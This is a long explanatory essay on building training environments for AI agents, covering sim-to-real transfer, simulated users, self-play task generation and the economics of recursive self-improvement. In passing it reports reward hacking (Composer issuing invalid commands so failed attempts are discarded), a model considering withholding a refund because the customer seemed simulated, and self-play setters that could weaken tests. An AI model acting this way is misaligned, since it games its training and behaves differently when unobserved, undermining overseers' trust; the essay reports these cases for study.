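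*Fara-1.5* (2026) tested whether training on a replica of a website improves a model's performance on the real site. The team built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, had an AI agent solve tasks in them, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to imitate the successful attempts. The model succeeded on 83.4% of tasks on the four live sites, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on data from other sites. The first model had more training data overall, so the replicas may not account for the whole difference.

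### Simulated tools

Copies of real software tend to be least faithful when something goes wrong. Xu and colleagues' pipeline, described earlier, builds imitation tools from documentation, which mostly covers normal use. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared imitations of the office suite Lark with the real product. Imitations based only on documentation returned generic error messages, while the real server returns specific codes. When the team also probed the real tools and copied their behavior, the responses became roughly three times as similar to the real ones. Generated websites also lack the interruptions and delays of real ones, so the pipeline in *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays.

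A language model can also stand in for the whole environment by predicting what each tool would return. Li, Inan and colleagues trained agents this way, without access to the real tools, in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025). *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) started from a small set of real interactions with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and expanded it into 4,000 simulated environments. Training in them raised an agent's scores on two OpenClaw benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the scores were only 66.7 and 47.8, so the second did not improve.

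The gap between simulation and reality is wider for robots. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a robot arm trained on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded in 14 of 40 real attempts. It did better than simpler systems trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations, but it still failed 65% of the time.

### Simulated people

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer in these environments is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

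Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated users differ from real ones. They had 451 people and, separately, 31 language models play the customers in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at the start and complained less. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

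The automatic grader checked whether the final database was correct. People considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. They considered 33% of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some of them may have been wrong, since a polite agent can leave a customer believing that a failed booking went through. But a grader that disagrees with customers this often is a poor guide to what they want.

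*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the difference matters for training. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant by RL, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. The copy trained with a language model told to play a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained version, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real people's chat messages won 58.1%.

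In this experiment, more compute helped when the simulator was based on data about real people, but it was a poor substitute for that data. On a benchmark of real user requests, replacing the role-playing model with a larger one brought no significant gain. With the simulator based on real chats, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate over its untrained version from 68% to 75%.

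Better prompts don't seem to close the gap between simulated and real users either. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. A classifier could easily tell simulated sessions from real ones under every prompt the team tried.

Imperfect simulated users can still be useful. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that strategies for asking questions carried over from simulated users to people. In *UserRL* (2025), models did better with real users than with simulated ones, but the real users were five computer science students who sometimes gave subtle hints.

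### From a simulated shop to a real one

Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses, has tested them in both a simulation and a real shop. In the simulation, Vending-Bench, an agent runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, negotiating and setting prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, agents could outperform humans in the simulation but did much worse in the real shop. Co-founder Lukas Petersson mainly blamed the human customers, who he said created strange situations. Anthropic employees, for example, talked the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss.

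The gap narrowed quickly. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) said that the real vending machines became workable after about six months, and that the company moved on to harder businesses, which were mostly doing badly. A café in Stockholm lost 6,000 (he didn't give the currency) in a few months under Gemini, which once agreed to a 99% discount. GPT then took over and seemed to do better, but it didn't have to manage the unusual demand that followed the café's opening.

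Real failures can also improve the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a second version with hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon also copies the full history of a real business and continues it in simulation, so it can repeat a single incident many times, for example to measure how often a radio-station agent would play a song associated with Nazi marches. This method still needs a real business to copy.

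### Reed's four premises

In his essay *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed argues that AI systems could automate AI research inside a data center and still not become good at most other work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed's four premises apply to different kinds of work.

The first premise is that skill requires practice. Reed points to models that beat law graduates on the bar exam but couldn't practice law. Xi and colleagues' agents also fit this view, because they gained little outside the environment where they trained. So does Claude Opus 4.8, which did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench. Petersson attributes the drop to Anthropic removing a part of its training that taught business skills. But a model doesn't have to practice the exact task. The model trained on *WebHarbor*'s copies improved on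 sites it had never seen. The premise seems right about broad kinds of work but too strong about individual tasks.

Reed's second premise is that nobody has recorded the steps of most work, so a model has no examples of it to learn from, however much it can learn from each one. Code on the internet is the product of programming itself, whereas text about fundraising or diplomacy is mostly description and advice.

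RL can get around this when the environment reacts correctly, because the model then produces its own examples. The *Fara-1.5* team built imitation mail, calendar, booking and other apps, so nobody had to hand over a private mailbox. An earlier model trained only on the public web solved 18.8% of new tasks in these apps, while one trained in the imitations solved 71.8%. The builders knew how a mail program should respond to a click, but nobody can specify with the same confidence how an investor will respond to a pitch, so the missing record is a serious obstacle there.

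The third premise is that a builder can't judge success at a task it doesn't understand. Reed asks how a model could tell, from the score on a become-president test alone, whether it had made its successor better at becoming president. A compiler or proof checker avoids this problem, but a customer-service grader only partly does, as the disagreement between Zhou and colleagues' grader and the customers shows. Even in software, passing the tests doesn't mean a maintainer would accept the work.

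Finally, Reed argues that some information doesn't exist until somebody acts. This is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that people reveal what they want through the choices they make in a market. Petersson's café is a small example. When his team asked GPT to justify the opening hours, it answered that there had been no sales outside them, although the café had never been open then. No amount of computation on those sales records would show how many people want coffee at 7 a.m., so the café would have to open then to find out.

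This premise applies mainly to new products, new prices and opponents who adapt. It doesn't cover habits that people have already shown, because a simulator can learn those from records, as Suh and colleagues' simulator did. Reed also exempts coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer. He accepts that a lab could recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras, but he expects this to be slow and expensive.

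### Is the world too big to simulate?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, and his former student Khurram Javed object more generally, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that no simulator or agent can capture more than a small part of the world's complexity, so an agent must keep correcting its picture of the world. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

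The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but a training environment doesn't need to contain the whole world. *WebHarbor*'s volunteers copied only the pages, data and functions that their tasks required, and training on these partial copies still transferred. The objection is stronger when nobody knows beforehand which details matter, as when simulating a shop's customers. It also applies over time, because real websites change and even a faithful copy becomes outdated.

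In the scenario Millidge described to Patel, a persistent gap between simulation and reality blocks progress altogether. He said this could happen if the ability to learn new things proves extremely hard to generalize and nobody solves continual learning (learning after deployment). He thinks this is unlikely, and the evidence above supports him. Training in copies of websites and tools improves performance on the real ones, though it can fail when the environment simulates a person.

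### Davidson's reply

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson, accepts that trained networks transfer poorly; for example, a network trained on chess can't play Go. But Davidson argues that learning algorithms transfer well, and that this is what matters. AI systems would first become superhuman at AI research by training on digital tasks. They would then develop an algorithm that could learn each real job from real data, using as little of it as a person needs.

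If he is right, environments only have to be varied enough to show which algorithms learn well, and don't have to resemble the jobs. A lab could develop an algorithm on coding and math, test it on *World of Warcraft*, accounting software and government IT systems, and keep changing it until it learns all of them quickly. A few real tasks would serve as a final check. This approach partly answers Reed, who doubts that researchers in a data center would have varied enough problems to compare learning algorithms.

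Davidson gives three examples of learning algorithms that transferred:

- AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, used one algorithm to master both chess and Go. In each game, however, it had a perfect simulator and a perfect grader, because the rules define the next position and the winner. It also played far more games than any human could. So it shows that an algorithm can transfer between faithful environments, but not that it can do without them.
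- Developers designed the Transformer, the network architecture behind current language models, for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. This shows that an architecture can be general. It doesn't show that it can learn from little data, since Transformers have needed large datasets.
- Human learning is the best example, because it is both general and efficient. Evolution shaped it for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. But it developed in the physical world, among real people, and later transferred to abstract problems. Davidson needs transfer in the other direction.

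He replies that evolution never selected directly for transfer, whereas a lab can measure it and select for it. That advantage makes his conclusion plausible. But nobody has yet built such a learner, so the examples can't show how soon one would arrive.

His reply also doesn't apply to the period before AI systems automate AI research. He grants that if RL keeps generalizing poorly, labs may have to build data for most parts of that research, which could cause significant delay.

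### Four months of recordings

Davidson estimates that collecting the real data would be quick if everyone cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months. That makes about 333 years of experience, which he rounds to 300.

The total is large, but no recording is longer than four months. A thousand recordings of loan officers would contain many loan approvals but few defaults, because most defaults happen later. The estimate is more convincing for jobs whose results appear within days. Covering 1,000 jobs would also require a million workers.

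Reed told Transformer that recording every employee of the chipmaker TSMC would take months and that the first attempt wouldn't work. He said such problems could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years. McIntyre, who builds environments, thinks recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current methods. Davidson could accept this, because he is counting on better methods. He and Reed disagree about whether the work would take months or years.

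### Four kinds of work

How much of this matters depends on what a faithful environment has to contain.

| Kind of work | What a faithful environment needs | What is hardest to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | exact statements and a proof checker | a sense of which results are worth proving |
| Software | the project, the programs it depends on, and tests | what users meant and what maintainers will accept |
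| Office work | working copies of applications, realistic files, and colleagues and clients who respond | unusual errors, unstated preferences, impatient people |
| Physical or commercial work | equipment and materials that behave correctly, customers and competitors | rare events, people's reactions, results that take months |

Built environments are most realistic in mathematics, where a proof that passes the checker during training would pass it anywhere. For proving a given statement, the gap between the built environment and the real one is therefore close to zero. Software is the next most realistic, because a container can run the same code as a user's machine. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference to math and coding results.

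Office work varies more in how well it can be reproduced. Reproducing an application mostly takes money, and a faithful copy of a complex product costs around $300,000. Clients are harder to simulate, and commercial work consists largely of dealing with them.

Models also sometimes notice that an environment is fake and then behave differently than they do for real users, according to Cursor's Federico Cassano in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In Vending-Bench, Anthropic's model Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and couldn't be harmed. Training that rewards such reasoning could teach a model to act differently when it believes a situation isn't real.

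### Is access to real use a third limit?

If some information comes only from real use, a lab needs deployment as well as labor and compute. Cursor already trains on such information. It releases a version of its Composer model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model, in a cycle that takes about five hours. In tests on users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

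These are small gains for a model that had already trained in simulated environments, so they don't suggest that deployment is the main limit in coding today. Training with real users doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Cursor used to discard attempts that contained an invalid command, and Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

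Unlike the other two inputs, some of deployment can't happen in parallel. With a five-hour cycle, a lab can update its model about 1,750 times a year. If a task's outcome takes a month to appear, the lab gets 12 rounds a year in which each can build on the last. More users provide more feedback per round, and more compute lets the lab learn more from it, but neither increases the number of rounds. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

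However, developers may not need much real data. *Qwen-AgentWorld* turned a small set of real interactions into thousands of environments. If this works in most fields, deployment will limit progress mainly where results are slow or people change their behavior in response to AI.

A lab also needs permission to use the data, and it can't get that permission just by hiring engineers or buying chips. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. He expects this to change once AI can create enough value from the data to pay for it, or once a company can have a model trained for its exclusive use. In competitive industries, he guesses that AI would learn to do most work within a year of an intelligence explosion, because firms that held out would fall behind. But he is less sure whether companies will agree to share their data than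 how long it would take to record their workers.

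## Can AI systems build useful tasks beyond the level of human experts?

Most of the environments described so far depend on work that people have already done. Agents turn old bug fixes into coding tasks, and vendors pay lawyers and engineers to write down what they know. This work can help a model catch up with the best people in a field. After that, there are no better human fixes to use as reference solutions, and no expert can show the model what it is still doing wrong. AI systems could therefore automate all the work of building today's environments and still run out of useful tasks once models reach that level.

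### The human-quality ceiling

In his Forethought essay, Davidson defines the "human-quality ceiling" as the best training material that labs can easily derive from human experts or from things people have built. A skilled undergraduate's demonstration lies below the ceiling, and a future superintelligence's would lie above it. He argues that labs have so far improved their data only by moving it closer to the ceiling, for example by filtering out bad text or hiring better experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training.

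Beyond the ceiling of human expertise, AI systems would have to construct better training material themselves. A model could spend a lot of compute on one problem, and its successor could then train to give the same answer quickly. The task in an environment could be to write better software than any that exists, whereas in many current environments it is to rebuild a program that people wrote. Davidson concedes that constructing such material is harder than extracting it from people, and that progress would slow when labs pass the ceiling.

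Davidson doesn't expect progress to stop at the level of human experts, because a grader that measures only the outcome can reward a solution that no person could have produced. Experts can also build tasks that they can check but not solve, so RL already yields some training material above their level. Davidson adds that labs have been getting close to that level in many areas. If software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the limits of human expertise probably have little effect on it.

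### The paradigm tax

Davidson also concedes that AI systems could be worse than human researchers at using new methods that the AI systems themselves invent. He expects AI systems to match human researchers while still learning much less efficiently than people do. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. They understand the Transformer because people have written millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it, and the original paper alone would not have been enough. If AI systems invent a replacement, they will have no such material to learn from, and environments built around the old way of working will be less useful.

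Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". A lab could address it by having AI systems write a large and varied body of examples, or by developing models that learn from fewer examples. It could also avoid the tax by keeping its old methods, but it would miss the benefits of the new ones. The tax would disappear once models could master a method from a short description and some practice.

AI research is a favorable case because a lab can try a new training method on small models and measure the results. Experiments can therefore supply some of the missing textbook, although they use compute that the lab also needs for other things. Davidson would be surprised if the ceiling and the tax together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

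### Would progress still accelerate?

Progress accelerates if each step takes less time than the one before. Davidson argues that losing the human stock makes every step harder by about the same factor, so the loss doesn't change whether progress accelerates. In an example from the Forethought newsletter's copy of the essay, steps of four months and one month become steps of six months and one and a half months.

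The table shows what different burdens would do to three steps that would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5 months.

| Burden | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 5 | 25 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 12 | 7.5 | 37.5 months |
| Only the last two steps take 1.5 times as long | 12 | 12 | 7.5 | 31.5 months |
| Every step takes six months longer | 18 | 14 | 11 | 43 months |
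| Steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long | 18 | 24 | 30 | 72 months |

The second row is Davidson's case. In the third, the lab passes the ceiling after the first step, so acceleration pauses once and then resumes. With a fixed delay of six months, perhaps for a real-world trial of each new method, the steps still get shorter, but none takes less than six months. In the last row, the burden doubles with each step, and progress slows.

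More generally, let $t_n$ be the length of step $n$ without the burden, and $b_n$ the factor by which the burden lengthens it. The next step is shorter than the last one only if

$$\frac{b_{n+1}}{b_n} < \frac{t_n}{t_{n+1}}.$$

In this example, the burden has to grow by less than 1.5 times between the first two steps and by less than 1.6 times between the last two.

Davidson expects the burden to stay constant because no step above the ceiling, early or late, can draw on better human data. The loss is therefore the same at each step, but the replacement could still get harder to build, for example if more advanced tasks take longer to check. The burden could also shrink, since better models may be better at constructing tasks.

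He also considers that data quality might get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. In that case, today's trend would already include some of the slowdown, and progress would speed up once labs passed the ceiling. He thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely, because extracting data and constructing it are such different activities.

### Is it easier to set a problem than to solve it?

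Davidson is confident that labs can get past the ceiling of human expertise because posing a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes, ask a model to factor the product, and check the answer with one multiplication.

Multiplying two large primes is easy and factoring the product is hard, so it is easy to produce problems that are hard to solve. But a useful training task also has to be within the model's reach and teach it something. Adjusting the size of the primes can keep the problems within reach, but the model may then get better at factoring and nothing else.

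Mathematics with machine-checked proofs comes close to the ideal case. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a program checks every step the same way, whether or not a person could have found the proof. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) calls a checker "sound" if every answer it accepts is correct. With such a checker, harder practice problems can help an agent improve. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), an agent improved its own code while its practice problems got harder. Its success rate on separate test problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, compared with 32.0% for the best agent that practiced on a fixed set.

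*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well enough connected. In practice, the model proposing theorems drifts toward artificially complicated ones, a problem the paper also addresses. The proof checker guarantees that a proof is correct, but a person or an AI system still has to choose theorems worth proving.

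Program speed is also easy to measure, even when a program is faster than anything experts have written. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), AI agents repeatedly rewrote a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. After about 50 rounds, it outperformed the human-designed winner of the 2025 competition on problems from 2024. The agents had used those same problems to improve their solver, which gave it an advantage. They also started from solvers that people had written, and their improvements got smaller over time. Still, timing the solvers could provide a reward for beating the best human work, even if no one knew how to beat it.

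The asymmetry mostly disappears for research judgment. The question of which of two research directions will lead to the better model in two years is easy to pose, but checking the answer means pursuing both for two years, and even then the better direction may lose through bad luck. Past projects have known outcomes, but they come from the existing stock of human work, and the model may have memorized those outcomes. A lab can build environments from experiments that finish in a day, but these teach judgment only about results that appear within a day.

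Long-run strategy is harder still. A company that enters a market can't go back and see what would have happened if it had stayed out, and the outcome depends partly on how its rivals respond. A grader would probably have to rely on a model's opinion of the plan. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) notes that a model trained without checkable answers is limited by the quality of the model that judges it.

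Davidson accepts that labs have much less data on good research taste than on coding. A reader of the newsletter copy suggested that this could prevent an intelligence explosion until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because research taste has to be updated as the field advances. In a footnote on a similar objection, Davidson expects that people will at first keep doing the parts of research that have little data. He thinks AI systems working without people could compensate by testing constantly and thinking for a very long time. That would keep research going, but it would take a lot of compute.

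### Models that set their own tasks

Several experiments have tested whether a model can improve by practicing on tasks it creates. Usually one copy of the model sets tasks and another tries to solve them. The task-setter scores highest on tasks that the solver sometimes gets right, and both copies learn from their scores. The experiments differ in where the correct answers come from.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter computes the output. The solver then gets puzzles like those in Sancaktar and colleagues' experiment, such as predicting the output. The task-setter doesn't need to know the answer, because running a program is easier than predicting what it will do.

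*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that creates tasks by breaking software, which is easier than repairing it. The model deletes code from real repositories or reverts old improvements, then weakens the tests to hide the damage. The solver has to make the original tests pass again. This method doesn't need people to write bug reports or test commands, but it still relies on repositories that people wrote.

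In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the task-setter explores a simulated set of apps, completes a task there and then describes it for a solver to attempt. The software compares the solver's final state with the task-setter's and gives partial credit for intermediate steps. Because the task-setter completes each task first, every task is guaranteed to be solvable, but the task-setter can't pose a problem it can't solve itself.

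*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside check on answers during training. A model invents math questions, a solver answers each one several times, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct.

| Experiment | Size of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 7 billion parameters | average on coding and math rose from 40.2 to 50.4 |
| Wei and colleagues | 32 billion | up 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro |
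| Liu and colleagues | 30 billion | solved 59.67% of app tasks, compared with 62.65% after training on human-written tasks |
| Huang, Yu and colleagues | 4 billion | math average rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth |

Models that set their own tasks can replace a lot of human task-writing. Throughout training, Wei and colleagues' model outperformed one that used the same repositories but was trained on human-written bug reports and tests. *Absolute Zero*'s model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its method also helped larger models more, with gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

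### Where the gains stop

The decline in *R-Zero* is the clearest failure. As the questions got harder, the share of majority answers that were right, judged against GPT-4o, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model started getting worse when about 71% of its answers were still right, while the largest kept improving until the figure was below 50%. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model less varied and amplifies its biases.

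Other systems leveled off without collapsing. The search agents in *Dr. Zero* (2026) peaked within about 50 training steps. In *SQL-Zero* (2026), where a model practices writing database queries, further rounds didn't add to the initial gain. Its generated tasks became less diverse, but the experiment doesn't show whether this caused the plateau. In *SCOPE* (2026), which uses rubrics to score open-ended work, gains shrank over three rounds. But an early plateau isn't inevitable, since the model in *MM-Zero* (2026), which works with images and text, was still improving in its fifth round.

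*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier experiments, using Lean and 3,323 given math problems. For each unsolved problem, the model wrote an easier related one to practice on. A frozen copy of the model, called the guide, scored these practice problems for relevance and clarity.

Without the guide, more than 80% of the practice problems eventually had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the given problems. The solver could learn to prove these, but this didn't help it much with the given problems. The full method, which includes the guide, had an estimated ceiling of 67.1% of the given problems solved, compared with 65.5% without the guide. The estimated ceiling for ordinary RL was about 7% lower than for the full method. When the task-setter didn't see the unsolved problems,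 self-play did no better than ordinary RL.

So this system needed a proof checker and a list of worthwhile targets from people. People also wrote the guide's instructions, after looking for flaws in generated problems during a long test run. The 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model, but it had produced 6.3 million outputs by then, while the larger model had only four attempts per problem.

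A cleverer task-setter could make matters worse, according to Wei and colleagues. In Go, a player can win only by playing better, so both sides keep learning. A task-setter, by contrast, gets its best score when the solver succeeds at a certain rate, whatever the reason. It could write a test that fails at random, hide a random fault in code too tangled for the solver to find it, or set longer and longer multiplications forever. Their model didn't do any of this, but when they asked it only to insert bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes. They recommend basing tasks on large amounts of varied real code and keeping the task-setter close to its original instructions.

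*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly argues that self-play stagnates unless each round adds information that the model can learn, and recommends seeking that information outside the system. A checker such as a Python interpreter can supply some of it by showing which of the model's guesses are right, but it can't show the model what accountants want from their software.

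### Have these models passed the human ceiling?

None of these training experiments tests Davidson's claim directly. Bailey and colleagues' problems range from grade school to undergraduate level, and Wei and colleagues' solver restores behavior that human programmers had already built. The results show that a model can make good use of human material without people writing each task, but not that it can keep improving once it has nothing left to learn from that material.

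*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) goes furthest in removing human-made data. It starts with two untrained models. One writes random-looking programs that produce data, and the other learns to predict that data. As the models use more compute, the second also improves predictably at modeling natural data it has never trained on. This proof of concept doesn't show that such a model could learn a profession, but it suggests that some useful structure can come from computation alone.

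*R-Zero* also roughly shows how the burden could grow. To obtain 1,000 questions with correct answers, the system would need to generate about 1,270 in the first round and 1,590 in the third, an increase of 25%. In the earlier example, the burden could grow 2.4-fold over two steps before the third step took as long as the first. But *R-Zero*'s rounds are much smaller than Davidson's steps, and the true burden is higher because the system can't identify the wrong answers and trains on them too. In mathematics, the burden from wrong answers needn't grow, because Lean doesn't become less reliable as theorems get harder. Choosing theorems that are worth practicing on could still get harder.

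## Would removing the labor limit speed up AI progress on fixed hardware?

If AI systems could build every environment a lab needs, the lab's models would probably improve faster. But the pace could rise once and then level off or fall back instead of continuing to rise. Anthropic has described a scenario of full self-improvement in which only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if each improvement in AI contributed enough to the next one.

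### The feedback loop in words and symbols

Research makes algorithms more efficient, so a lab needs less compute to train a model of a given capability. The lab can then train a more capable model on the same chips. That model does more of the research, which makes algorithms more efficient again. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this loop into an economic model. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of the lab's best model. An elasticity, written $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress is self-sustaining if it accelerates even though human staff and compute stay constant, which requires

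$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The second term describes the feedback loop through AI, and equals how much efficiency raises capability multiplied by how much capability speeds up research.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If the left side is 0.8, the next two doublings take 13.8 and 15.8 months. If it is 1.2, they take 10.4 and 9.1 months. So progress can slow down even when AI contributes a lot to research, though it slows less than it would without AI.

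### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers, here called $r$, $u$ and $c$:

$$r \times u \times c > 1.$$

- $r$ is the return to research, or how many times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so $r$ is about 1.
- $c$ is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. It is roughly 6.5.
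- $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of capability. Nobody has measured it well.

The loop therefore sustains itself if $u$ exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown then that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive.

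The fourfold estimate is probably too high, since engineers may overestimate their own gains, and faster engineering doesn't speed up the experiments they are waiting for. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A doubling of research speed over the same 16 points would be a gain of only about 4% per point.

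But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point has increased recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. The estimate that efficiency triples each year covers only pretraining. For all of training, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year, now that labs use much more compute to run AI researchers. The table shows how the threshold changes with these rates.

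| Annual growth in efficiency | Annual growth in research effort | Return to research, $r$ | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3× | 5× | 0.7 | 23% |
| 10× | 5× | 1.4 | 11% |

The 9% estimate exceeds the threshold only in the second row, and the 4% estimate never does. This suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is small enough that better data could change this conclusion.

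### Where do environments enter the loop?

In the version of the model that allows for bottlenecks, data, which includes RL environments, is a separate input to capability alongside algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Better AI models currently lead to more data partly by bringing in revenue, some of which the lab spends on experts and vendors. Automated environment construction adds a more direct route, in which a better model builds better environments for its successor.

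We can extend the condition to include this second loop. Let $d$ be the number of capability points a model gains when the stock of useful environments grows by a factor of about 2.7, and let $b$ be the proportional increase in the rate of construction from one more point of capability. If the existing stock makes new environments neither easier nor harder to build, the two loops add up:

$$r\,u\,c + b\,d > 1.$$

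With the 9% estimate, the first loop comes to about 0.56, so the second would have to add 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If doubling the stock of useful environments adds one point of capability, $d$ is about 1.44, and each point would have to raise the rate of construction by about 30%. Nobody has measured either effect for a leading lab.

Fixed hardware makes this harder because training on each environment takes compute. The invented lab from earlier could train on 50,000 tasks a year. Once its AI systems can build that many each year, the second loop can continue only if the tasks get better.

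### Why automating one input gives a spurt

Suppose that reaching a certain level of capability takes 50 units of compute for pretraining and 50 for RL. AI systems then make RL more efficient by building better environments, while pretraining stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

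Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and $A$ is the overall efficiency.

| Improvement in RL efficiency | Compute for pretraining | Compute for RL | Total compute | Overall improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1× |
| 2× | 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.33× |
| 10× | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.82× |
| 100× | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.98× |
| Unlimited | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2× |

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of compute, split equally between pretraining and RL, as Grok 4's seems to have been. Making RL ten times more efficient saves 45 units, but a second tenfold improvement saves only 4.5. Progress speeds up at first, but the overall improvement can never exceed twofold unless pretraining also gets more efficient. If RL had used 90 of the 100 units, the limit would have been tenfold.

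The calculation covers only compute savings. New environments may also teach skills that no amount of additional pretraining would, and the formula gives no limit for those. But the same logic applies to inputs other than compute. For example, if better environments require human judgment about what to teach, faster coding helps less and less as judgment takes up more of the remaining time.

A spurt can also end because one process approaches a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, no optimization can make it more than twice as fast.

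AI systems will probably first speed up work that is easy to check. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with autonomously making several improvements to the software that runs its models, where a test can quickly show whether the new version is faster. A new model architecture is much harder to evaluate, since an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

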